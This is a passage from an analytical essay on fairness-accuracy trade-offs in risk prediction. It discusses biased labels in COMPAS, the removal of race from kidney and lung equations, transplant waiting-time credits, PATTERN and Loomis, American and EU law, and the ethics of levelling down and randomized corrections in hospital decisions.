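Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) studied the same question with simulations in *Unlocking Fairness*. In one set, they treated the re-arrest labels in the COMPAS data as the truth and selected defendants so that the groups' base rates were equal. They then added bias against one group to the labels and trained models on them. Models closer to demographic parity were sometimes less accurate when measured against the biased labels, but they were more accurate than an ordinary model when measured against the original labels, and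 their advantage grew with the amount of bias.

When Wick and colleagues kept the real difference in base rates, parity reduced true accuracy until they had added enough bias to the labels, and then it began to help. When the training data left out many of the disadvantaged group's positive cases, two of the fairness methods overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. Wick and colleagues didn't test any post-hoc methods, and they say their conclusions don't apply where their assumptions fail.

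Dutta and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind. If a fair model is less accurate than it could be on biased data, there is always some ideal population for which the same model is both fair and as accurate as possible. A measured loss of accuracy can therefore be an artifact of the biased data. The proof is only weak evidence that this is true of any particular loss, because its ideal population may not resemble the real one.

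### Whether the trade-off is a myth

Cofone goes further and calls the general trade-off between fairness and accuracy a myth. Nobody can measure what a court cares about, so models predict a measurable proxy, such as re-arrest. Measured accuracy therefore depends on the chosen proxy, and a model that predicts the proxy less accurately may predict the real outcome more accurately. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai apply this argument to COMPAS. They argue that fairness constraints can correct distortions in re-arrest data, so a model that is worse at predicting re-arrest need not be worse at predicting reoffending.

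Cooper and Abrams make a similar point about research that measures the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They argue that if past unfairness shaped the labels, these studies are really weighing fairness against unfairness.

Cofone accepts that a trade-off exists when three conditions hold: the fairness standard doesn't already include accuracy, the label closely tracks what matters, and the label is unbiased. He misapplies the first condition by counting equalized odds as a standard that includes accuracy because it compares error rates. Error rates can be equal but high, and the earlier examples show that reaching equalized odds can greatly reduce accuracy even with perfect labels.

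The second condition is also doubtful. If a share ε of labels is wrong purely at random, and equally often for everyone, then

Measured error = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true error.

If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, a correction that raises the true error rate by 5 percentage points appears to raise it by only 3 when measured against those labels.

The third condition is the important one, and Cofone is right that no general rule can hold for it. An accuracy loss measured against a biased label may be a real loss or actually a gain. Cofone acknowledges that a correction can do too little or too much, depending on the size of the bias. Equalizing a rate across groups removes exactly the right amount of bias only if the true rates are equal.

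The objection therefore hardly affects the intensive-care predictions, because hospitals rarely make mistakes in recording deaths. It matters much more for costs, visits, diagnoses and arrests. Hospitals can check a doubtful label against another measurement, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared costs with signs of chronic illness. Courts have no comparable record of the offences that individual defendants committed without being caught.

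## Group adjustments adopted, removed or barred in hospitals and courts

Hospitals were adjusting scores by group long before Hardt and colleagues proposed their corrections. Researchers put race into the standard equations for kidney and lung function to make the estimates more accurate, and medical bodies have since removed it for equity. A parity correction instead adds a group adjustment for equity and loses some accuracy. The two cases still show what happens to errors, treatment and money when a whole country changes how race affects a score, but not how much accuracy a parity correction would lose, because nobody chose the new equations to make a rate equal across groups.

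Beyond these two equations, a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools, according to KFF's health policy brief *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). Dozens of tools still use race, according to Oza's *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (2026).

### The kidney multiplier

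Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly requires infusing a chemical and tracking how fast the body clears it, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when kidneys fail. In the studies behind the older equations for estimating GFR, Black participants had more creatinine on average than other people with the same measured GFR, so the developers added a multiplier that raised Black patients' estimates. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* reports an increase of 21.2% in one common equation and 15.9% in another.

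Multiplying one group's scores has the same effect as giving that group a separate threshold. American patients can begin to build up waiting time for a transplant when their GFR falls to about 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. The 15.9% multiplier for Black patients turned an unadjusted estimate of 17.3 into a reported GFR of 20, so their threshold was in effect 17.3.

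In July 2020 two kidney organizations set up a task force on the use of race. After ten months of work it recommended that all American laboratories switch to a new equation without race, relying mainly on a study by Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. The study compared estimates with measured GFR in 4,050 people, about 580 of them Black. It tested dropping the race multiplier, which gave Black patients the estimate meant for everyone else, and refitting the equation to the original data with race left out. The task force chose the refitted equation.

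| Creatinine equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, other participants | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| Old equation, multiplier dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| New equation fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

Both ways of removing race more than doubled the difference in error between the groups. Dropping the multiplier left nearly all of the error with Black patients, while refitting split it about evenly. When Inker and colleagues varied the weight of Black participants in the development data from 0% to 100%, the size of each group's error changed, and so did the split, but the difference between the groups did not.

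For Black patients, the new equation underestimates kidney function by about as much as the old one overestimated it. An overestimate can hide kidney disease and delay a transplant, whereas an underestimate can lead to an unnecessary diagnosis. Anyone who thinks overestimates are worse has a reason to prefer the new equation for Black patients, even though it is no more accurate. For other patients, the median overestimate grew from 0.5 to 3.9. Most of these errors are clinically small. Under every equation, at least 85% of estimates in both groups were within 30% of the measured value.

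A second blood test, for cystatin C, reduced the conflict. Healthy kidneys also remove this substance, and its level varies less with race at a given GFR than creatinine's does. Equations that used both substances and left out race were more accurate than the new creatinine equation, and the difference between groups was smaller. More than 90% of their estimates were within 30% of the measured value in both groups. Chen and colleagues recommend adding a new measurement in this way instead of a new adjustment.

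The case for the race multiplier may also be weaker outside the United States. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, a study of people in England with moderate kidney disease, found that removing the multiplier from the older equations did not significantly reduce accuracy for Black patients. But it also found that the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate for Black patients than for white patients. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, estimated that the two-substance equations had an average error of 1.8 units for both Black and non-Black participants, but the estimate for Black participants was far less certain, with a margin of more than 4 units either way.

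### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for the national transplant list, barred race-based estimates of kidney function in July 2022. This did not make up for the time people had already lost because their old scores kept them off the list. In January 2023, the network therefore told kidney programs to find every Black candidate who would have qualified sooner without the race multiplier, and to request credit for the lost time. Only candidates registered as Black or African American are eligible, and a program needs records to support the claim, according to *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, a briefing to the network's board (Poff, 2025).

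The waiting-time credit reached 21,119 candidates between January 2023 and June 2025, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants*, which describes a study of 181,314 people on the list. The average gain was 1.7 years. *National Policy Associated With Increased Kidney Transplants for Black Patients*, a release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital system of one of the researchers, gives the main result as 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates.

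The researchers found no fall in other candidates' chances of a transplant. Doctors who wrote an accompanying editorial took this as evidence against the fear that Black patients could gain only if others lost. Rohan Khazanchi, one of the researchers, was more cautious and told Oza that the supply of kidneys may have grown in the same years. With a fixed number of kidneys, an extra transplant for one candidate means one fewer for another, so the finding doesn't rule out that the credit itself reduced other patients' chances.

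Many of the patients the credit was meant for also did not receive it. At one transplant center, *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* counted 274 eligible Black patients, of whom 109 received credit. Another 104 lacked the required laboratory records, and the rest had already had a transplant, left the list or died. The median credit was 1.7 years, and one patient received 21 years. Patients who had seen doctors regularly were more likely to have the records, so the policy did the least for those whose kidney disease had not been monitored.

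With this remedy, the network tried to use each candidate's own test results to put them where they would have been under a different equation, whereas a parity correction would have aimed to give Black and white candidates equal transplant rates. A hospital that set a race-specific threshold to equalize true positive rates would change decisions for people whom no earlier calculation had harmed.

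### Lung function, where no direct check exists

Spirometry measures how much air a person can breathe out and how quickly. Clinics compare the result with a prediction for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and until recently the same race. Suppose a Black patient breathes out 3.4 liters. If a race-based equation predicts 4.0 liters, the patient is at 85% of the predicted volume, which counts as healthy. If a race-neutral equation predicts 4.4 liters, the same breath is 77% of the predicted volume, below the usual limit of 80%.

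The race-neutral equations for lung function date from 2022 and are a weighted average of the older race-specific ones. The American Thoracic Society recommended them in April 2023. If every American clinic adopted them, about 12.5 million people could be reclassified as having or not having impaired breathing. Findings of low lung volumes without blocked airways, one broad type of impairment, would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people.

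Whether such a finding helps or harms a person depends on what follows from it.

| Decision | Projected effect on Black people | Projected effect on White people |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility for firefighting | 754,000 more adults disqualified | 1.27 million fewer adults disqualified |
| Veterans' disability payments | $1.1 billion more a year | $0.5 billion less a year |
| Place on the 2020 lung-transplant list | Earlier | Later |

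These are projections from health surveys and past records, and the firefighting figures include many people who would never apply. Since 2021, priority on the transplant list has not depended on spirometry. In surgery, the effects can conflict even for one patient. Surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend lung cancer surgery for Black patients, which may spare some of them dangerous complications but deny others a cure.

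The two sets of equations predicted symptoms, hospital stays and deaths almost equally well, never differing by much more than 0.01 on the same scale as AUROC. At the usual cut-off for abnormal lungs, however, the race-neutral equations generally flagged more of the Black patients who went on to have these problems and also more of those who did not. The reverse happened for White and Hispanic patients. Removing race therefore had much the same effect as giving each group a new threshold on an unchanged score, and patients gained or lost because institutions kept their old cut-offs.

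Researchers could test the kidney equations against measured GFR, but they have no such test for lung equations because the dispute is over what a healthy lung should be able to do. The older equations treated the lower average lung volumes of apparently healthy Black volunteers as normal. If some of those volunteers had undetected disease, the adjustment made the equations look more accurate by counting the effects of that disease as normal. This is another case of a biased outcome label, and more data of the same kind won't correct it.

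Later studies found a change in the same direction. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that the new equations increased the number of Black people classified as having restricted lungs by nearly 40%. At a safety-net hospital, *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found fewer normal results among Black patients and more among White and Hispanic patients. Neither finding shows how many of the new diagnoses are correct.

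More clinicians support the switch to race-neutral spirometry equations than understand its effects. In one national survey, *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, 64% of respondents preferred race-neutral equations and 9% preferred race-specific ones. *From Recommendation to Reality* describes another survey in which most clinicians supported the switch, but only half could correctly answer two questions about how it would change results. In *Author Reply*, lung researchers Cooper and Stanojevic (2026) call for re-examining decisions based on thresholds. That seems the right focus, since a clinic could keep the new equations and still use different cut-offs for surgery and disability payments.

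### Sex and race in criminal risk scores

Courts have been more willing to adjust for sex than for race. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a COMPAS report that rated him high-risk. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that COMPAS violated his right to due process by taking his sex into account. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument. It reasoned that men and women reoffend at different rates, so ignoring sex would make predictions less accurate for both, and that using sex to improve accuracy served defendants as well as institutions.

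The ruling is narrow. The court did not rule on equal protection, the constitutional guarantee that usually governs sex classifications, because Loomis had not claimed a violation of it. The court also found no proof that the judge had relied on Loomis's sex in choosing the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS only alongside other reasons, and required a written warning that some studies had raised questions about how such tools classify minority offenders. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. *Loomis* gives some support to adjustments that make a score mean the same for men and women, but none to changing an accurate score so that error rates match.

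The federal prison system separates men and women more fully than COMPAS does. Under the First Step Act of 2018, it scores prisoners with a tool called PATTERN, and those rated minimum or low risk can generally use credits from prison programs to leave prison earlier. PATTERN has separate scales for men and women, each with its own points and cut points between risk levels, but no separate scales or cut points for race. It ranks prisoners fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.79 in the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021).

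That review also found that PATTERN overpredicted general reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners in several comparisons, while its violence scales underpredicted violent reoffending for some groups. Race-specific cut points could in principle have corrected both errors. Raising the general cut point for a group whose risk the tool overpredicted would have improved accuracy and released more of its members. Lowering the cut point on a violence scale that underpredicted a group's risk would have kept more people in prison, so better calibration would not have reduced every disparity.

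The Justice Department chose changes to its risk assessment tool, PATTERN, that apply to everyone scored on the same scale. According to the National Institute of Justice, the department removed two items believed to worsen racial disparities after public comment on the first version. In 2022 it introduced a corrected version with new cut points between risk levels, but it did not set different ones by race. The institute also reported that year that officials were considering other data inputs, changes to the model and a new definition of reoffending. PATTERN counts both new arrests and returns to prison as reoffending, so people can be counted as reoffending for breaking the rules of their supervision. The institute's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) again tested the tool for racial and ethnic neutrality, and added information on individual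 items by race.

No court system appears to have adopted race-specific thresholds for a risk score. The closest American practice is in death penalty cases. States may not execute people with intellectual disabilities, and an IQ of around 70 is a common marker. In individual cases in several states, prosecution experts have added points to the IQ scores of Black and Hispanic defendants, arguing that the tests understate their abilities. Adding ten points has the same effect as lowering the cut-off from 70 to 60. These adjustments have helped make some defendants eligible for execution. California banned the practice in 2020.

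In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, complained that Canada's prison service used psychological and risk tools that nobody had shown to be accurate for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court held that the service had broken its legal duty to take reasonable steps to keep its information accurate. The service had to find out whether the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners, and change or stop using them if they did not. The court did not order separate thresholds.

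### What American law allows

Whether a correction is lawful is a separate question from whether it is right. American judges first ask whether an institution used race, and only then what that achieved. They are therefore as suspicious at first of a race-specific threshold that corrects a misleading score as of one that makes accurate decisions worse, although the two affect patients and defendants very differently.

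The Constitution's equal protection guarantee binds public bodies, including courts, prisons and public hospitals. A government that classifies people by race must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few policies pass this test. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions. The Court criticized the programs because judges could not measure their goals and the preferences had no clear end. It also named two interests that earlier cases had accepted as compelling: remedying specific, identified instances of illegal discrimination and preventing imminent danger in prisons.

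An equal false positive rate is measurable, but a judge could still regard it as racial balancing, which the Supreme Court rejects as a goal in itself. The transplant credit is easier to defend because it responds to a known calculation and each candidate must document the loss. Using race to predict danger is harder to defend than either. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the Court condemned testimony at a Texas capital sentencing that a man was more likely to be violent because he was Black, even though his own lawyer had called the witness.

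Sex classifications face a somewhat easier test, but statistics alone may not satisfy it. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state cited drunk-driving arrests, which involved 2% of young men and 0.18% of young women. The Court struck down the law because the link between sex and drunk driving was too weak to justify treating all young men differently. PATTERN's scales use much more information about each person, so their legal risk is lower, though not zero.

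Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a practice that affects racial groups unequally does not violate equal protection unless the government intended to discriminate. A court can therefore use the same threshold for every racial group even if false positive rates differ widely, but using a separate threshold for one group to close that gap may be unconstitutional. Some statutes also restrict practices with unequal effects, but President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own rule against unequal effects in programs it funds.

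Congress has banned group-specific thresholds in employment testing. During the 1980s the federal employment service reported scores on an aptitude test as percentiles within each applicant's racial group, so that employers could pick the top scorers from each group. In 1989 a National Academy of Sciences committee defended some adjustment, observing that the test wrongly screened out a larger share of capable Black workers than of capable white workers, a gap in true positive rates. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 ended the practice by making it unlawful to "use different cutoff scores" on employment tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

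The ban shows that lawmakers have considered and rejected nearly the same correction, though it does not cover hospitals' treatment decisions or bail. Judges have allowed some different standards for men and women. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court allowed the FBI to require 30 push-ups from male trainees and 14 from female trainees if the two standards required equal fitness. The reasoning resembles a calibration repair, since the different numbers were supposed to represent the same level of fitness.

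All this gives public bodies a legal reason to remove inputs, redefine the outcome or retrain a model instead of setting thresholds by race. The decisions may not differ much, since Wilms and Heitz found that a model trained under a fairness constraint can end up applying group-specific thresholds without being given the group label. Courts have not settled how to treat a model whose developers used race in training but left it out of the finished tool.

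### The federal rule on clinical tools

The equal protection clause does not bind private hospitals, but civil rights statutes cover nearly all of them because they accept federal money. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs. A 2024 regulation applies it to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers both software and paper triage flowcharts, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

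The regulation requires hospitals to make continuing, reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, sex or another protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. These duties took effect in May 2025 (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025, *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity*). The regulation does not ban such inputs, so a hospital can keep one that it can justify.

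The duties depend on a model's inputs, so they fit the kidney multiplier better than the problems in most of this literature. A hospital that corrects a model with race-specific thresholds has to examine the correction. If the hospital leaves the model alone and the model does not use race, the duty to search for protected inputs does not cover the model on the basis of race, however unequal its error rates are. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but a patient would have to show that the unequal errors amount to discrimination.

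In October 2025, in a case led by Tennessee, a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions of the 2024 regulation that dealt with gender identity. The ruling left the duties on decision tools in place, and HHS (2026), the federal health department, told hospitals in June 2026 that the core protections remain in effect. It is less certain how vigorously the department will enforce those duties.

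Federal transplant policy has moved further against any use of race. A Medicare rule that took effect in July 2026 includes a statement that allocation decisions "should not be made on the basis of race", as quoted in *Trump Admin Ends Biden's Organ Transplant by Race Policy* (2026), an article in the conservative magazine The Federalist. Opponents could use this principle to challenge the waiting-time credit, which only Black candidates can receive. Defenders of the credit can answer that it undoes an earlier use of race.

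Patients are suing over the earlier use of the multiplier. *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that a Black veteran may proceed with a claim that inflated kidney scores delayed his transplant. In a proposed class action, the United Network for Organ Sharing replied that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*. Neither case has established that the multiplier was illegal.

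### European law

The European Union is stricter than the United States about some adjustments for accuracy. Its Racial Equality Directive covers healthcare and forbids treating a person less favorably because of race, with no general exception for rules that improve prediction. The directive lets member states adopt measures to prevent or compensate for racial disadvantage, which might protect some corrections. Unlike the court in *Loomis*, which reasoned that accuracy serves everyone, the EU's highest court ruled in *Test-Achats* (2011) that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums, even where statistics supported the difference.

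The EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as race if they strictly need it to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards that include deleting the data afterwards. This permission covers testing and adjusting a system. It does not authorize a hospital to record each patient's race and use it to set that patient's threshold, which would still have to satisfy data protection and equality law.

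Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts about a crime are still allowed, but many count as high-risk. A separate directive on police data forbids profiling that leads to discrimination based on race and other sensitive traits. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices.

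## When a correction wrongs patients

A correction can be lawful and still wrong the patients it affects. In most medical decisions, the person who might benefit from a treatment would also suffer its side effects. The risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile therefore depends on that person's interests, as it did for the man who would accept a biopsy at 20%. A hospital that moves the threshold to equalize a rate between groups gives some patients care that serves their interests less well.

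In the ward that gave antibiotics to patients with at least a 30% risk of infection, the way to reach equal opportunity with the smallest loss was to refuse antibiotics to 126 randomly chosen patients in group A with a 40% risk. Most of them have no infection, but the doctors cannot tell in advance which ones. By the hospital's weights, the expected harm to each of them equals that of a one-in-seven chance of leaving an infection untreated, and the refusals do not improve care for anyone in group B.

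Raising group B's rate instead would harm the group the correction aims to help. Nine out of ten patients at 10% risk don't need the antibiotics, so treating one of these patients does twice as much expected harm as refusing to treat a patient at 40% risk.

The hospital's 30% threshold might also account for antibiotic resistance, which harms other people, and a patient who fears side effects might prefer to wait even at 40%. Resistance is a reason to change the threshold for everyone, and the patient's preference is a reason to change it for that patient, but neither is a reason to change it for a whole group.

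*Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of medical decision. In a "non-polar" decision, doctor and patient both want an accurate prediction because it helps them weigh benefit against harm. In a "polar" decision, the patient wants a particular score whether or not it is accurate. Patients competing for organs or intensive-care beds want a high priority score, while people facing involuntary commitment or quarantine want a low risk score. Paulus and Kent argue that fairness between groups is an issue only in polar decisions, where people's claims conflict. In non-polar decisions, their concern is bias, meaning data or modelling faults that make predictions worse for one group.

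By this distinction, the ward's decisions about antibiotics are non-polar. But the same score can serve both kinds of decision. For example, a hospital might use a patient's predicted risk of death both to advise the family and to allocate beds. If it changes the scores to make the allocation fairer, it will mislead the family, so it would do better to change only the rule for allocating beds.

### The levelling-down objection

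The philosopher Derek Parfit named the levelling-down objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. If half the people in the world were blind, blinding everyone else would remove the inequality, so anyone who holds this view has to accept that doing so would make the world better in at least one respect. Many people find that absurd, because blinding the others would help nobody. Temkin uses this example in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* and calls the objection perhaps the most powerful argument against egalitarianism, although he rejects it.

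Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy apply the objection to the method of Hardt and colleagues in *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022). They imagine a model that predicts a deadly disease whose preventive treatment has severe side effects. Making the model less accurate for one group would not help anyone in the other. They add that randomization makes the problem worse, because its purpose is to lower performance to the level of the worst-served group.

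Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell extend the criticism to much of the field in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. Their definition of levelling down includes both making every group worse off and lowering better-served groups to the level of the worst. In one of their examples, a cancer screening model can reach parity by missing more cancers in the group it used to serve better. This improves a fairness score that is based only on the gap between groups. They find that researchers rarely report the information needed to justify such a result.

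The Oxford Internet Institute's *Unfair Fairness*, a website for general readers, explains how a developer can level down unintentionally. The developer starts by changing the model's least confident predictions for the worse-served group. Each further change is more likely to be a mistake, and eventually the errors become intolerable. If a gap remains, the developer can close it only by making predictions worse for the other group.

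As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum acceptable harm thresholds, also called minimum rate constraints. A hospital might require a model to detect at least 80% of cancers in every group. If the model detects 90% in one group and 70% in another, the hospital has to raise the lower rate but has no reason to reduce the higher one. Mittelstadt and colleagues apply these constraints by post-processing, usually with some loss of overall accuracy, so they accept a less accurate model if the correction benefits the worst-served group.

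A minimum true positive rate can still harm that group. To raise group B's rate in the ward from 70% to 80%, the hospital would have to treat about 240 more patients at 10% risk, of whom 216 would have no infection. By the hospital's own weights, the net harm to group B would equal missing about 69 infections. The minimum would help group B only if the hospital met it by using a better test, or if its original threshold for the group had been too high.

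*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* combines equality between groups with a minimum for each group, so an institution cannot reach equality by making the better-off group worse off. The paper applies this to utility, meaning how much people benefit or suffer from decisions. A minimum utility suits medicine better than a minimum detection rate. A hospital that set the minimum at each group's present net benefit could not refuse antibiotics to group A's patients at 40% risk, or give them to group B's patients at 10% risk.

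### Whether equality still counts for something

Some egalitarians reply that equality is only one value among several. They can say that blinding the sighted would be terrible overall but would still remove an unfairness. Parfit (2012) thinks this reply is not enough, because we should reject a theory if its claims about which facts can make an outcome better are implausible, even if its overall verdicts are right.

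Temkin instead attacks the principle that he thinks gives the objection its force, which is that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for nobody in any respect. He offers proportional justice as a counterexample. Many people think it is bad if the wicked are better off than the good, even when making the wicked worse off would help nobody. He also points to choices that determine who will be born. A policy might lead to the birth of people whose lives are worse than the lives other people would have had. It would make none of them worse off, because they would not otherwise have existed.

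These cases give some reason to doubt the principle, but they do not justify levelling down in a hospital. Someone can hold Temkin's view and still give equality much less weight than untreated infections. Temkin also cares about undeserved inequality in how people's lives go, which is different from a gap in true positive rates. The correction raises the number of infections the ward misses in group A from 50 to 100 and leaves the number in group B at 70. The true positive rates now match, but the gap in untreated infections has reversed and grown from 20 to 30. Group A also had more infections to begin with, so it is not obvious that it was ever better off.

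Another option is prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. A prioritarian hospital might pay for a better blood test for group B even if the same money would find more infections in group A. It would never make group A worse off without helping someone. Temkin argues that prioritarians do not value equality itself, because they care about how badly off people are and not about how they compare with others. Most of the practical reasons for helping a badly served group do not depend on that comparison.

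Some egalitarians object only to inequalities that result from wrongdoing. If the model works badly for group B because the hospital neglected to study patients in that group, those patients have a justified complaint. The hospital should study them and improve their care, since worse care for group A would not remedy the neglect.

Inequality can also damage relationships. If patients in group B learn that the model misses more of their infections, they may conclude that the hospital cares less about them, and some may stop coming. Mittelstadt and colleagues take relational harms such as stigma and loss of solidarity seriously, but they argue that levelling down can cause them too. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public pools after courts had ordered the city to desegregate its facilities. The closures applied to Black and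 white residents alike, but many people saw them as an insult to Black residents.

Levelling down might still be defensible if it prevented enough relational harm to outweigh the missed treatments. A hospital would need evidence that levelling down restored trust, but the retrospective studies of patient records did not measure trust. The hospital would probably earn more trust by finding more of group B's infections than by missing more of group A's.

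### Deciding treatment by lot

Lotteries can be a fair way to distribute medical care. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, discuss the philosopher John Broome's view that "fairness requires that claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". If several patients have equal claims to a kidney and there are too few kidneys, a hospital can still treat them equally by choosing at random, so that each has the same chance.

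The lottery in the ward does not fit this description. The hospital has enough antibiotics for everyone who should get them. The lottery also gives unequal chances to people with equal claims. A patient at 40% risk has a 42% chance of being refused treatment in group A and none in group B.

After the correction, 70% of infected patients in each group get treatment, but this true positive rate is a ratio for the group, not each patient's chance of treatment. In group A, an infected patient is certain to get antibiotics if the model scored them at 80%, has a 58% chance at 40%, and has no chance at 10%. A system can even equalize rates between men and women, and between Black and white people, while giving Black women a lower chance than anyone else. A defender might still argue that the relevant claims belong to infected patients, who are treated at the same rate in both groups. Castro and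 Loi reject this kind of argument, which they attribute to the philosopher Sune Holm.

Some randomized corrections also ignore what a hospital knows about its patients' needs. The method of Pleiss and colleagues replaces the scores of randomly chosen patients with their group's base rate, so patients at 10% and 60% risk could both be scored at 27.5%. Broome's lottery doesn't justify this, because it is for patients whose claims are equally strong. These patients' claims differ, and the hospital had evidence of the difference before it overwrote their scores.

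People also accept chance when they have no good reason to prefer either option. Doctors in clinical trials assign treatments at random because they do not yet know which works better, and the patients consent. Hardt and colleagues likewise restrict their lottery to people with middling scores, whose cases might seem too close to call. Weerts and colleagues argue that this does not justify the method, because a middling score may reflect a badly calibrated or overfitted model instead of real uncertainty about the person. They add that the method puts no limit on how wide the middle range can be, so at the extreme it could decide every case in a group by chance. In the ward, the doctors are uncertain whether a patient at 40% risk is infected, but not about whether to treat, because they already treat everyone at 30%.

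Weerts and colleagues add that a lottery makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for the result. They cite psychological research which found that people are less willing to accept a coin toss as the stakes rise, especially in matters of life and death.

The main wrong would remain even if the correction did not involve chance. With more detailed scores, the hospital could reach the same true positive rate by raising group A's threshold. It would then refuse treatment to the patients who stood to gain least, which is better than refusing it at random, but it would still withhold worthwhile treatment without helping anyone else. Chen and colleagues were therefore right to object to some randomized corrections in clinical work, but the objection also applies to fixed thresholds that have the same effect.

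### What a doctor could tell the patient

One useful test of a correction is whether a doctor could explain the resulting decision to the patient. An honest doctor in the ward would have to tell a patient at 40% risk that the hospital normally treats at 30%, but that a lottery had ruled out antibiotics to match another group's error rate. Most patients would presumably ask for the antibiotics anyway, and the correction would fail if the doctor agreed. If the doctor said nothing about the lottery, the patient could not make an informed choice.

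Overwriting the scores means the doctor doesn't know either. A doctor who sees 27.5% would tell the patient that treatment is not worthwhile, and both would believe it, though the system's designers would know otherwise. Weerts and colleagues question whether machine learning practitioners have the moral authority to make such choices, and want them to be open about their moral reasons.

Other group-specific decisions are easier to explain. A doctor could tell Asian patients that a race-blind diabetes score understates their risk, so the clinic screens them at a lower score. A doctor could also explain a lottery, in which six patients with equal claims needed beds, only four beds were available, and the hospital drew lots. The two patients who lost might be angry, but the doctor could give them a reason that took their interests into account.

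Hospitals often choose a cheaper test over a better one without asking each patient to agree, and the savings can pay for someone else's care. Some may object, then, that patients have no right to the most accurate model available. But when treatment is plentiful, a hospital that ignores a prediction it already has saves only the cost of the treatment. If that cost is large enough to matter, the hospital has a reason to raise the treatment threshold for everyone.

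### When treatment is scarce

The objection is weaker when treatment is scarce, because treatment denied to one patient can go to another. Suppose an intensive-care unit has one free bed, which would raise one patient's chance of survival by 30 percentage points and another's by 25. Giving the bed to the second patient would save slightly fewer lives on average, but that patient would still benefit greatly. A hospital might accept saving slightly fewer lives if, for example, it had long neglected the second patient's group.

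Weerts and colleagues conclude that levelling down may be justifiable when resources are limited. In their example, a company can interview only a few applicants, so wrongly rejecting one creates an opening for another. They suggest that an applicant from an advantaged group might be willing to give up an interview to compensate for historical injustice. It would be much harder to expect a patient to give up an intensive-care bed they need.

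Even when treatment is scarce, some parity standards are not sensible. In the ward with only 800 courses of antibiotics, equal opportunity meant treating 37 fewer infections in one group and only 9 more in the other. Intensive care adds another problem, because a risk score may predict death rather than how much a patient would benefit from a bed. Some patients at very high risk will die even with intensive care, and some at low risk will survive without it. A hospital that equalized true positive rates for death could therefore give beds to people who gain little from them. This is a practical concern because prediction models informed decisions about intensive-care triage during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Introducing the Team Card*, a paper on governing medical AI.

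Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, argue that scarcity widens relative gaps between groups even without a biased model. They derive the relation

D ∝ exp(t × ρ × Δ),

where D is the relative disparity between two groups, t is the threshold that scarcity imposes, ρ measures how accurately the system ranks people, and Δ is the underlying gap between the groups.

Suppose need follows a bell curve in both groups, with the average half a standard deviation higher in group A. If a hospital can treat everyone whose need is above group B's average, it treats 69% of group A and 50% of group B, a ratio of 1.4. If it can treat only patients more than two standard deviations above that average, it treats 6.7% of group A and 2.3% of group B, a ratio of 2.9. If a less accurate ranking halved the apparent gap between the groups, the ratio at the higher threshold would be only 1.8.

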